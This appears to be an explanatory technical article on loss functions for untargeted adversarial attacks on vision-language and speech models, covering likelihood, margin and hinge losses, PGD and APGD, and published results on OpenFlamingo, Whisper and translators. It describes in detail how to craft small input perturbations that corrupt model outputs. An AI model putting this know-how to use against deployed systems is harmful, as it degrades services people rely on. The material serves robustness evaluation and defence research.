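# Loss functions for untargeted attacks on text-generating models

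## What does an attacker maximise when any wrong answer will do?

An untargeted attack on a machine-learning model makes a small change to the input so that the output is wrong, and any wrong output will do. A targeted attack aims for a specific output that the attacker has chosen. Researchers first studied both on image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph. Similar changes work on models that write text, including systems that translate, transcribe speech, caption images and answer questions about images.

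In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo, an open-source model that takes images and text and writes text. They altered images to make a correct caption less probable, without choosing what the model should write instead. Each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Before the attack, the model captioned one photograph "A herd of horses grazing in a field." Afterwards, it wrote "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." The caption for a plane taking off became "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl."

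Attackers using gradient-based search can't directly maximise the damage to a model's text output, because that damage has no useful gradient. They instead maximise a differentiable substitute, called a surrogate loss. Their choice of surrogate affects how much damage they find, and therefore how robust the model appears in a test.

### How a model assigns probability to a text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and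 −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model selects a token, adds it to the context and repeats the computation. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

The probability of a whole text y, given an input x such as an image or a recording, is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, called the negative log-likelihood (NLL). A three-token caption whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.36 and an NLL of about 1.02. If an attack lowers the middle token's probability from 0.8 to 0.01, the NLL rises to about 5.4, even though the other two probabilities stay the same.

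A separate step, decoding, turns the probabilities into words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same input always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "the" a third of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax adjusts how random sampling is, and lower temperatures bring it closer to greedy decoding. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. Sampling makes attacks harder to test, because the output can change between two runs even if the input hasn't been altered.

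To compute the NLL of a particular caption without decoding, an attacker feeds the model the caption's own earlier tokens at every position and reads off the probability of the next one, regardless of what the model would have written. This is teacher forcing, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the ordinary way to train a language model. It is convenient for attacks because the text stays fixed and every term in the sum has a gradient. If the caption begins "A herd of horses", teacher forcing scores its later tokens given that opening, even when the attacked model would now begin with "A giraffe".

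### Why a classifier has an obvious loss and a text generator does not

The damage an attacker cares about is the task loss. The attacker looks for the input x′ with the highest task loss inside a perturbation budget, the limit on how far x′ may stray from the original x:

maximise ℓ(output(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Most attacks on images measure the distance from the original image by the largest change to any single pixel value. Schlarmann and Hein set the limit on this change, ε, to 1/255 in some runs and 4/255 in others.

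For an image classifier, the task loss is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. This function has no useful gradient either, because it stays at 0 until the label flips. But the classifier's training already supplies a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the true label's probability. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the attack on a classifier this way, with a surrogate function in place of the misclassification. A high enough cross-entropy guarantees a wrong label. With ten classes, for example, some other label must be more probable than the true one once the true label's probability drops below one tenth.

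With a text generator, lowering the probability of one correct answer does not guarantee a wrong one. The speech recogniser Whisper has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs, and many of them may be right. For *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) collected fifty human descriptions of each picture in their test sets. The descriptions of one picture range from "A cow is standing in a field" to "A furry animal with horns roams on the range". Lowering the probability of the first sentence may move the model to the second, which is also a correct description.

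Schlarmann and Hein had to stipulate which text to attack, and for each image they chose one of the supplied human captions. In VizWiz, a set of questions about images with ten human answers each, they found that one of the answers was often "unanswerable" while others were accurate. They sampled from the accurate ones unless more than half of the answers were "unanswerable".

Decoding also removes the gradient. A slight change to the image shifts every probability slightly, but greedy decoding returns the same words until one token overtakes another, and then the text changes abruptly. Measures of damage compare finished texts, so they also stay flat and then jump. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, describe task losses such as a speech recogniser's error rate as combinatorial and non-decomposable, which means the score depends on the whole transcript and can't be split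 into a sum over its parts. They also argue that the losses used in training approximate these task losses poorly.

Targeted attacks avoid most of this problem. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes an untargeted attack as maximising the loss on the correct answer and a targeted attack as minimising the loss on the wanted one. For text, these objectives differ more than their formulas suggest. If a targeted attack gives every token of its chosen sentence a probability above one half, greedy decoding must produce that sentence. An untargeted attack can make one correct sentence very improbable without determining which sentence replaces it.

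### One step of projected gradient descent

Attackers usually increase a differentiable loss with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack on classifiers. It also works on text generators that take images or audio, because those inputs are still lists of numbers.

1. Run the model on the current input and compute the loss, for instance the NLL of a correct caption under teacher forcing.
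2. Backpropagate to the input, with the model's weights fixed. The result is a gradient with one entry per pixel value, giving the direction in which that value should move to raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project: return any value that has left the budget to its edge.

Each step computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y)), where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. Suppose a pixel value started at 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 2. If the value is now 123 and the gradient is positive, the step raises it to 125 and the projection brings it back to 124. The sign of the gradient is enough because the budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker gains by changing all of them.

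Attacks on audio work the same way, but they change waveform samples instead of pixels. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tied the budget to the loudness of each recording by requiring the speech to stay at least 27 decibels above the disturbance. Their formula limits the change in any sample to about 4.5 per cent of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude. They computed the disturbances on public speech recognisers, then applied them to privately fine-tuned versions of those models without querying the private ones. They were testing transfer, the effect that an attack built on one model has on another. The average word error rate rose from 16.4 to 92.6.

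PGD requires the attacker to choose the step size α, and a bad choice weakens the attack. Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a long run may be no stronger than a short one. Their alternative, APGD, starts with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 per cent of the iterations. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the highest loss found has changed since the last check. After each halving it resumes from the best input found so far. The attacker has to choose only the number of iterations. The average gain is small. With cross-entropy as the loss, the most reliable fixed-step setting left classifiers correct on 54.84 per cent of inputs, and APGD left them correct on 54.00 per cent. Schlarmann and Hein used APGD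 against OpenFlamingo, but started with a step of ε because that made their attacks stronger.

Words cannot be changed by small amounts such as 1/255, as pixel values can, so some attacks on text inputs use the gradient only to rank substitutions. Every token enters the model as a vector, and the dot product of the gradient at that vector and the difference between a candidate's vector and the current one estimates how much the swap would raise the loss. The estimate can be badly wrong because a swap changes the vector by a large amount, so the attacker then runs the model on the best few candidates. Other attacks don't use gradients. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) tries synonyms for a single word and keeps the version whose encoded text is least similar to the encoded image. The limit on such attacks is the number of words changed. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training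 Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) allows one substituted token, and *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) learns a replacement word for use across many texts. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shifts the prompt's vectors instead of replacing words, which an attacker who can only type text could not do.

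### Measures of damage

Speech recognition has the simplest measure, the word error rate. This is the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the model's transcript into the reference transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference. In an example from the textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, the transcript of a 13-word telephone remark has six wrong words, three extra words and one missing word, so the rate is 10/13, or 76.9 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because insertions count as errors.

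Papineni et al. (2002) introduced BLEU to evaluate machine translation. It measures what share of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in human reference translations. A brevity penalty lowers the scores of very short outputs, and a repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. For example, if the output is "the" seven times and no reference contains the word more than twice, the single-word score is at most 2/7. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many papers.

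CIDEr, a measure by Vedantam and colleagues, scores image captions by how similar they are to what most people write. It reduces words to their stems and splits each caption into sequences of one to four words. It then weights each sequence by its frequency in the caption times log(N/n), where N is the total number of images and n is the number whose captions contain the sequence. A sequence found in the captions of every image therefore has zero weight. The score is the cosine similarity between the weighted counts of the model's caption and those of each human caption, averaged over the human captions and the four sequence lengths. "An eagle is perched among trees" gets credit for "eagle" and "perched" and almost none for "is". *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) uses a variant, CIDEr-D, that limits the credit for repeated words and penalises differences in length.

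Papers report CIDEr on an enlarged scale where good models score above 100, so a single score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Schlarmann and Hein made one by shuffling human captions among 1,000 COCO photographs, which gave an average score of 3.01. OpenFlamingo scored 84.01 on unaltered COCO images when given no example images. The attack reduced this to 9.59 with a budget of 1/255 and to 1.69 with 4/255. At the larger budget, the model's captions were therefore less similar to the correct ones than captions of unrelated photographs were. Some outputs had collapsed into strings such as "spider web spider web", which may explain part of the gap.

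Question answering is usually measured by task accuracy, which scores a model's answers by how well they match human ones. For a question about the colour of a red bus, "red" scores and "blue" does not. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, OpenFlamingo's accuracy fell from 34.72 to 1.92 per cent at an attack budget of 1/255. Long answers rarely match the reference word for word, so evaluators may give another language model the question, the reference answer and the output, and ask whether the output is correct. That model can accept "a London double-decker" where the reference has "a red bus", but it can also be wrong.

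The attack success rate is the share of initially correct outputs that count as wrong after the attack. If 80 of 100 answers were right beforehand and the attack spoils 60 of those, the rate is 75 per cent. For captions and transcripts, researchers must first decide how low a score counts as wrong, so two papers with different thresholds can report different rates for the same outputs.

### Families of surrogate loss

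The losses differ in what they optimise and in what an attacker needs to compute them. In the table, the clean answer is the model's output on the unchanged input, and a reference answer is a correct answer written by a person.

| Loss | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Makes a fixed text less probable | A reference answer or the clean answer; output probabilities |
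| Score margin | Shrinks the lead of each answer token over its nearest rival | The clean answer or a reference answer; logits |
| Divergence | Moves the next-token distribution away from the clean one, often measured by KL divergence | The clean answer; full output probabilities before and during the attack |
| Uncertainty | Spreads probability over more tokens, which raises the entropy | Output probabilities; no correct answer |
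| Representation distance | Moves internal vectors away from their clean values | Internal activations, sometimes of the image encoder alone |
| Estimates of the task loss | Raises the measured damage as directly as possible | An answer to compare against; in some versions only queries |

All but the last require gradients, which means access to the weights of the attacked model or a similar one. Representation distance requires access to the smallest part of the model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes full access to the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into vectors. Because many systems reuse public encoders, an attacker can create the image using an open model and then use it against another system with the same encoder.

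An untargeted attack can push the model away from a reference answer, if someone has written one, or from the model's own clean answer, which is available for any input. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* uses the clean answer, but that answer may already be wrong. OpenFlamingo scores only 34.72 per cent on OK-VQA, so an attack that pushes it away from its clean answers would often start from a mistake and might correct it.

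### What a failed attack proves

A single input within the budget that produces a wrong answer proves the model is vulnerable at that budget, whichever loss the attacker used to find it. A failed attack proves much less, since the attacker may have stopped too early. Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo on a sample of 100 images, keeping the same loss and a budget of 1/255. The model's CIDEr score was 73.88 after one iteration of APGD, 19.39 after 100 and 7.49 after 5,000. An attacker who stopped after one iteration could have concluded that the model was fairly robust.

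More iterations do not help when the gradient of the loss has vanished. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, they had measured how high one loss could climb on the networks they tested, and Croce and Hein later showed how the same loss can fail elsewhere. When a classifier gives the true label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to 0, and the computer's limited precision rounds it to exactly 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

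Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published classifier of small photographs whose gradients had vanished at almost every pixel. They divided all its logits by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, and ran PGD again. The attack had been ineffective before, but now it found many more errors. They then retested more than 50 published classifiers with a combination of attacks that included APGD and a second loss. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 per cent. A text generator applies the same softmax at every token, so an attack on its likelihood can run into the same vanishing gradients wherever the model gives one token almost all the probability.

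## What happens when the attacker lowers the likelihood of the correct answer?

The simplest surrogate loss is the negative log-likelihood of an answer that the attacker takes to be correct. The attacker fixes that answer, y, and looks for the change δ to the input that makes it least probable:

maximise −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Developers train text generators by making the same sum smaller, so code for the loss and its gradient already exists for almost every open model. Some of that code averages the loss over the tokens instead of summing it. For a single answer, this doesn't affect PGD, since dividing the gradient by the number of tokens leaves the sign of every entry unchanged.

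### Choosing the answer to attack

The attacker can take y from the dataset or from the model. If y is the dataset's reference answer, as in the tests by Schlarmann and Hein, the attack lowers the likelihood of an answer labeled correct. If y is the model's answer to the clean input, the attacker needs no labels and only one extra run of the model. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* uses clean answers in its attack on prompt vectors. The attack raises the loss on these answers by adding the same shift to many different prompts, with the shift's Euclidean length kept below a limit.

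Researchers face the same choice when they score an attack. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) disturbs the tokens into which a model converts a recording, without computing the likelihood of any transcript. It then measures the word error rate against the model's own transcript of the undisturbed recording. This rate measures change from that transcript, so an attack that happened to correct a mistake in it would count as damage.

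If the model would not have written the reference answer, an attacker can raise the loss on that answer without changing the model's output. Suppose a photograph shows a brown horse, the model's caption is "a brown horse", and the reference caption is "a brown mare". Under teacher forcing, the model gives "mare" a low probability after "a brown", and the attacker can raise the loss by lowering that probability further while the caption remains "a brown horse". If the reference has a different opening, such as "there is a mare in the field", nearly every term in the sum comes from a sentence the model would not have written.

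Using the model's own answer to the clean input avoids this problem at the start of the attack. With greedy decoding, each token in that answer is the most probable one at its position, so lowering any token's probability far enough changes the output. Once a token changes, the loss no longer matches what the model generates, because teacher forcing still scores the later tokens as continuations of the original text.

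### How the gradient weights each token

At one position in the answer, let zⱼ be the logit of token j and let c be the token that the answer has there. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

ℓ = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The first term has a derivative of −1 with respect to z_c and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to zⱼ is exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is just pⱼ. Adding them gives

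∂ℓ/∂z_c = p_c − 1, and ∂ℓ/∂zⱼ = pⱼ for every other token j

The attacker moves up this gradient, so each step lowers the answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p_c and raises each rival's logit in proportion to that rival's probability.

The attacker controls the input and not the logits, so the chain rule adds one more stage. For the whole answer, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = Σₜ (1 − pₜ)(rₜ − gₜ)

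Here pₜ is the probability of the answer's token at position t, gₜ is the gradient of that token's logit with respect to the input, and rₜ is the average of the rival tokens' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Each position contributes a direction in which to move the input, weighted by 1 − pₜ.

In the caption "a brown mare", let the three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01.

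| Token | Probability | Loss | Pull on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| brown | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| mare | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

"Mare" accounts for 87 per cent of the loss and 66 per cent of the total pull, although the model would not have written it. Lowering its probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds another 4.61 to the loss without changing the caption. Lowering "brown" from 0.50 to 0.20 would probably change the colour in the caption, but it adds only 0.92. An attacker who maximises the sum therefore gains five times as much from lowering "mare". The incentive to keep lowering it remains, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, and the pull on the token settles near 1 rather than shrinking to zero.

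The rivals' derivatives make this problem worse. If the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.90 after "a brown", the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of "horse" is +0.90, so the attack raises that logit even though "horse" is a correct word.

The gradient for "a" is too weak. Lowering the logit of "a" by one unit raises the loss by only 0.02, whereas the same change for "mare" raises it by 0.99. If a single other token held all the remaining probability, the logit of "a" would have to fall by about 4.6 relative to that token's logit before the two were equally likely, and the gradient's magnitude would stay below 0.2 for the first three of those units.

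A classifier has only one such term. PGD discards the size of the gradient, so a weight of 0.01 does no harm unless rounding turns the gradient into exactly zero, as Croce and Hein demonstrated can happen. In a text generator, the weights also affect which tokens set the direction of the step. If two logits are about equally sensitive to the input, a token with probability 0.99 contributes roughly one per cent as much to the gradient as a token with probability 0.01, and it will seldom change the sign of any entry.

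An attacker who uses the clean answer "a brown horse" starts with pulls of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.10 on its three words. Most of the pull is on "brown", the word the model is least certain about and the one a small change to the image is most likely to alter. Once "black" has replaced "brown", however, the pull on "brown" grows towards 1, and later steps keep lowering the probability of a word that is already gone. One wrong word may be all the attacker needs in a short answer to a question, but with a long transcript the attacker may use many of the remaining iterations on words that have already changed.

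The waste may be smaller in practice than this arithmetic suggests. The tokens of an answer all depend on the same encoded image or recording, so a change that disrupts the encoding can lower many of their probabilities at once.

### Misspelled and substituted words in translation

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, raised the translation loss by misspelling the source sentence. Their models translated French, German and Czech TED talks into English and processed each source word as a string of characters. The attacker could replace, insert or delete a character, or swap two neighbours, and used the gradient to rank every possible replacement after one forward and one backward pass through the model. On the German test set, the rank correlation between estimated and actual rises in the loss was 0.61, which is enough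 to help choose edits but leaves many of them misranked. The attack excluded any edit that produced a word in the vocabulary, since turning "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked) should change the translation.

In the untargeted test, the attacker altered every word at once, using the edit estimated to be best for each. Replacements chosen by gradient lowered the BLEU score for French to 4.27 out of 100, compared with 6.98 for random replacements. Insertions showed almost no difference, with scores of 4.74 for chosen edits and 4.85 for random ones. In German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that untargeted tests are a poor way to compare attackers on such brittle systems, and then tested attacks on single chosen words.

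A narrower explanation for their result is also possible. With a spelling mistake in every word, the translations were already so bad that choosing the mistakes better could hardly make them worse. A test with one or two edits per sentence would have better measured how much the likelihood gradient helps.

*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) replaces whole words and uses the attack to improve the translator. The attack maximises the NLL of the reference translation. At each position sampled for replacement, it chooses the word that changes the current word's vector most nearly in the direction of the loss's gradient. A language model limits the choice to ten words that fit the context. For Chinese to English, the attack replaces a quarter of the source words.

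Cheng and colleagues then trained the translator to produce the original reference from the altered sentence. They made similar replacements in the English words that teacher forcing supplies to the model, so that it would also learn to recover from its own mistakes. BLEU on unaltered text rose by up to 2.8 points for Chinese to English and by up to 1.6 for English to German. The loss was therefore good at finding useful training examples, but these gains don't measure how badly a determined attacker could damage the translations.

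When an edit changes the meaning of the input, a higher loss on the old reference does not prove that the model made an error. In one of their examples, the original sentence says that "he" is disabled, and changing one Chinese character makes it "she". The translator responded with "one of her handicapped people", which is wrong. But a correct translation would have begun with "she", and a shift towards that translation would also have raised the loss on the old reference, which begins with "he".

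### Captions and questions about images

Changing a pixel value by 1/255 does not alter what a photograph shows, so the original reference stays correct. Schlarmann and Hein tested the likelihood loss on a 9-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo, which joins a public image encoder, CLIP, to a language model. They attacked 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, using 500 iterations of APGD. On COCO, the CIDEr score fell from 84.01 to 9.59 at a budget of 1/255, a typical drop. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, it fell from 59.57 to 7.45 at the same budget and to 1.17 at 4/255. Accuracy on the VizWiz questions fell from 17.94 per cent to 3.05 per cent at 1/255 and 2.06 per cent at 4/255.

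OpenFlamingo can also take captioned example images before the image it has to describe. Four examples raised its clean COCO score to 94.56 but gave almost no protection. At 1/255 the score fell to 11.30 when the attacker could change only the image in question, and to 11.09 when the attacker could change the examples too. The attack also worked without the smaller pixel changes. When Schlarmann and Hein kept only the largest 60 per cent of the changes and set the rest to zero, the score without examples was still only 24.99 at 1/255.

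They also ran a targeted attack, which minimises the NLL of the chosen caption, on the 100 COCO images for which they varied the number of iterations.

| Iterations | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Success rate of targeted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0 |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0 |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12 |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69 |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83 |

After ten iterations, the untargeted attack had cut the captions' score roughly in half, but no targeted attack had succeeded. Any wrong word helps an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack counts as a success in this table only if the model writes the whole chosen caption.

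The untargeted score was still falling at 5,000 iterations, so the main results probably understate the damage possible at 1/255. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 iterations for those results, the most that was feasible for them. The score also depended on the choice of images. With the same loss, budget and number of iterations, it was 15.72 on the sample of 100 images and 9.59 on the sample of 1,000. Their experiments show that lowering the likelihood of the correct answer is enough to break an undefended model, but not whether another loss would have done so faster, because they used no other surrogate loss.

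Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, also used likelihood as the default. They attacked two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions from the VQA v2 dataset. They describe the objective as the model's internal loss, typically related to negative log-likelihood (NLL), but their formula contains the image and the question but no answer, so it is unclear which text the attack made less probable.

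Their results look very different from those for OpenFlamingo. LLaVA answered 87.4 per cent of the questions correctly on clean images, 80.4 per cent at a budget of 2/255, 76.8 per cent at 16/255 and still 51.4 per cent at 255/255. Llama started at 42.8 per cent and lost 10.4 points at 4/255, but only 5.4 points at 128/255. Because Llama's accuracy fell less at large budgets, Fox and colleagues judged it more robust in relative terms.

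A weak attack would explain these figures better. A budget of 255/255 lets every pixel take any value, so the attacker could replace the photograph with a picture of something else. A model can guess many yes-or-no answers without seeing the picture, but an attacker with full control of the image should be able to push accuracy well below the guessing rate. The figures for Llama also suggest a weak attack. Every image within a budget of 4/255 is also within 128/255, so a thorough search could not do less damage with the larger budget. Sampling error, which Fox and colleagues put at three to four points, may account for some of the reversal.

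Fox and colleagues ran the search for only 5 to 30 iterations, depending on the budget, whereas Schlarmann and Hein ran 500. They also used half-precision arithmetic, which can round small gradients to zero. More than half of Llama's answers were wrong before the attack began, which left less accuracy for the attacker to remove. Meta, Llama's developer, reports a clean accuracy of 75.2 per cent on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to their own prompts and settings.

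### Speech recognition

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, by raising the cross-entropy of the correct transcript. They ran 200 steps of PGD on each of 75 English recordings from LibriSpeech. They limited the disturbance by its signal-to-noise ratio. At 40 decibels, its amplitude is a hundredth of the speech's. For comparison, they added white noise at 0 decibels, which is as strong as the speech. The table gives word error rates in per cent for the multilingual models.

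| Whisper model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 |
| Base | 74 | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| Small | 244 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Medium | 769 | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| Large | 1,550 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

At every size, the attack did slightly more damage than random noise of a hundred times the amplitude. Whisper's large and varied training set helped against random noise but not against the attack. Olivier and Raj ran the same tests on a SpeechBrain model trained on far less data. Under white noise, its error rate was 89.1 per cent, against 52.0 for Whisper Small. Under the attack at 40 decibels, the SpeechBrain model's error rate was 63.2 per cent, close to Whisper Small's 61.5.

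Larger Whisper models had much lower error rates under attack. They may be harder to fool, or only harder to attack with this loss. A more accurate model may give the correct tokens probabilities closer to 1, which would shrink the gradient from each token and slow the attack. With one surrogate loss and a fixed number of steps, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Running more steps on the larger models would have been a simple check.

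In the same paper, Olivier and Raj at first had trouble using a targeted attack to make Whisper write a chosen sentence. They traced the difficulty to the first token, which was particularly hard to change, and found that doubling its weight in the loss worked well.

An attacker can also ruin a transcript without computing a loss on it. The multilingual models detect the language before they transcribe, and the later tokens depend on the result. Thirty steps of PGD towards a wrong language, at 45 decibels, raised Whisper Medium's word error rate above 100 per cent for Armenian and Lithuanian. For English and Italian, which have much more training data, the attack usually raised the rate by 16 to 60 points. An attack on the transcript's likelihood can miss this weakness, because if teacher forcing supplies the correct language at the start, the loss doesn't reward changing it.

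Four years later, Nafez and colleagues still attacked speech recognisers through the training loss on the reference transcript. For Whisper, this loss is the NLL under teacher forcing. Two of their other models, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, use connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A CTC model gives a probability distribution over characters, plus a blank symbol, for each short slice of audio. The decoder merges repeats and drops blanks, so many slice-by-slice sequences yield the same transcript. The loss is minus the log of the total probability of all sequences that yield the reference transcript. This is also the transcript's NLL, but it needs no teacher forcing because the prediction for one slice does not depend on text the model has already written.

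Raising the loss affected Whisper and the CTC models differently. Whisper mostly inserted words, either repeating a phrase over and over or writing fluent text unrelated to the recording. After one attack, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit thanking the audience for watching. A reader could not tell from such a transcript that anything had gone wrong. The CTC models mostly dropped words, replaced them, or broke them into misspelled fragments, and the errors stayed close to the damaged part of the recording. Whisper's insertions have no fixed limit, so its error rate of 164.2 per cent on attacked Arabic speech partly reflects how much text it inserted, not only how many words it lost.

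Nafez and colleagues also built a defence that trains the recogniser on recordings attacked with this loss. For attacks computed on the public models, it cut the average word error rate from 92.6 to 27.8 per cent. The protection was much weaker when the attacker could compute gradients on the defended model. For Polish speech on Whisper Medium, the error rate was 24.2 per cent under attacks computed on the public model and 57.5 per cent under attacks computed on the defended one.

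To check that their transferred attack was strong enough, they compared it with three others. On the same Polish test, PGD with 1,000 steps reached 22.5 per cent, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that also penalises the size of the disturbance reached 23.5 per cent, and AutoAttack, the combination of attacks that Croce and Hein had used on classifiers, reached 22.7 per cent. On Portuguese, PGD with 1,000 steps reached 25.3 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for the attack in the main results.

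The comparison varies the search method much more than the loss. The Carlini and Wagner attack and part of AutoAttack originally use differences between logits. Nafez and colleagues considered these losses undefined for transcripts of varying length, so they used the training loss in the Carlini and Wagner attack and left out the affected part of AutoAttack. As a result, all three comparison attacks maximised the same kind of loss that had produced the defence's training examples, except for one component of AutoAttack that raised the word error rate directly. The objection to logit differences is partly justified for CTC models, since no single character is the correct one for a given slice of audio. With Whisper, however, teacher forcing supplies a correct token and a full set of logits at every position, so an attacker can compute the difference there.

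## Does a loss on the score margin work better than likelihood?

Under the likelihood loss, a word that the attack has already changed keeps contributing to the gradient, while a word the model is sure of contributes very little. A loss on the score margin fixes both problems. On image classifiers, attacks using margin losses have found errors that attacks using cross-entropy missed, in one case on nearly every image. Nobody knows whether margin losses also do more damage to text generators, because no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two losses on these models with equal budgets.

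### The margin and the hinge

At one position of the clean answer, let c be the clean token. Its margin is its lead over the strongest rival:

m = z_c − max z_j, taken over every other token j

The attacker maximises −m, which becomes positive when a rival's logit exceeds that of c. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so it drops c at that point. The probability of c has no such threshold, because c can lose the top place with a probability of 0.49 or keep it with 0.05, depending on how the other tokens share the rest. The margin equals log(p_c/p_r), where r is the strongest rival, because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum.

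*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the same condition for rounding errors. The top token changes only if a rival's logit gains on it by more than the gap between the two. In that paper, rounding moved a typical logit by about 0.026, so two nearly tied tokens can swap places without an attack.

The derivative of −m is −1 for the clean token's logit, +1 for the strongest rival's and 0 for all others. A token with probability 0.99 therefore gets the same pull as one with probability 0.50. But −m has no upper limit, so an attacker who sums it over the answer could keep raising the total by pushing down a single token that is already lost. A hinge removes that incentive by capping each token's contribution at a constant κ:

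ℓ = min(κ, −m)

Once another word outscores the original by κ, the term stops growing and its gradient is zero. For example, an attack on the clean answer "a brown horse" might put "black" ahead of "brown" without affecting the other two words.

| Token | Probability | Strongest rival's probability | Margin | Pull under likelihood | Pull under hinge, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 1 |
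| brown | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| horse | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.10 | 1 |

Under likelihood, 89 per cent of the pull still goes to "brown", which the model no longer writes. The hinge loss puts all of it on the two words that are still intact. The hinge loss also helps when an attacker works from a reference answer. If the reference is "a brown mare", the model scores "horse" above "mare" from the start, so "mare" gets none of the pull under the hinge loss, compared with two thirds under likelihood.

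One drawback of the hinge loss is that it pushes equally hard on words that matter little to the caption, such as "a", and words that matter more, such as "horse". Changing "a" to "the" requires shifting the margin by 4.6 but does the caption no harm.

### Classifiers that only looked robust

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used a margin loss to break a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains one network, then a second of the same shape on the first one's output probabilities. The defender divides the logits by a temperature, for instance 100, during training but not in use. The second network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. If the top logit's lead over the next would have been 5, it becomes 500, so the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero.

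The defence had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which used a hinge loss on the logits, succeeded every time. It was a targeted attack, so the hinge measured how far the target label's logit was below the highest logit among the other labels.

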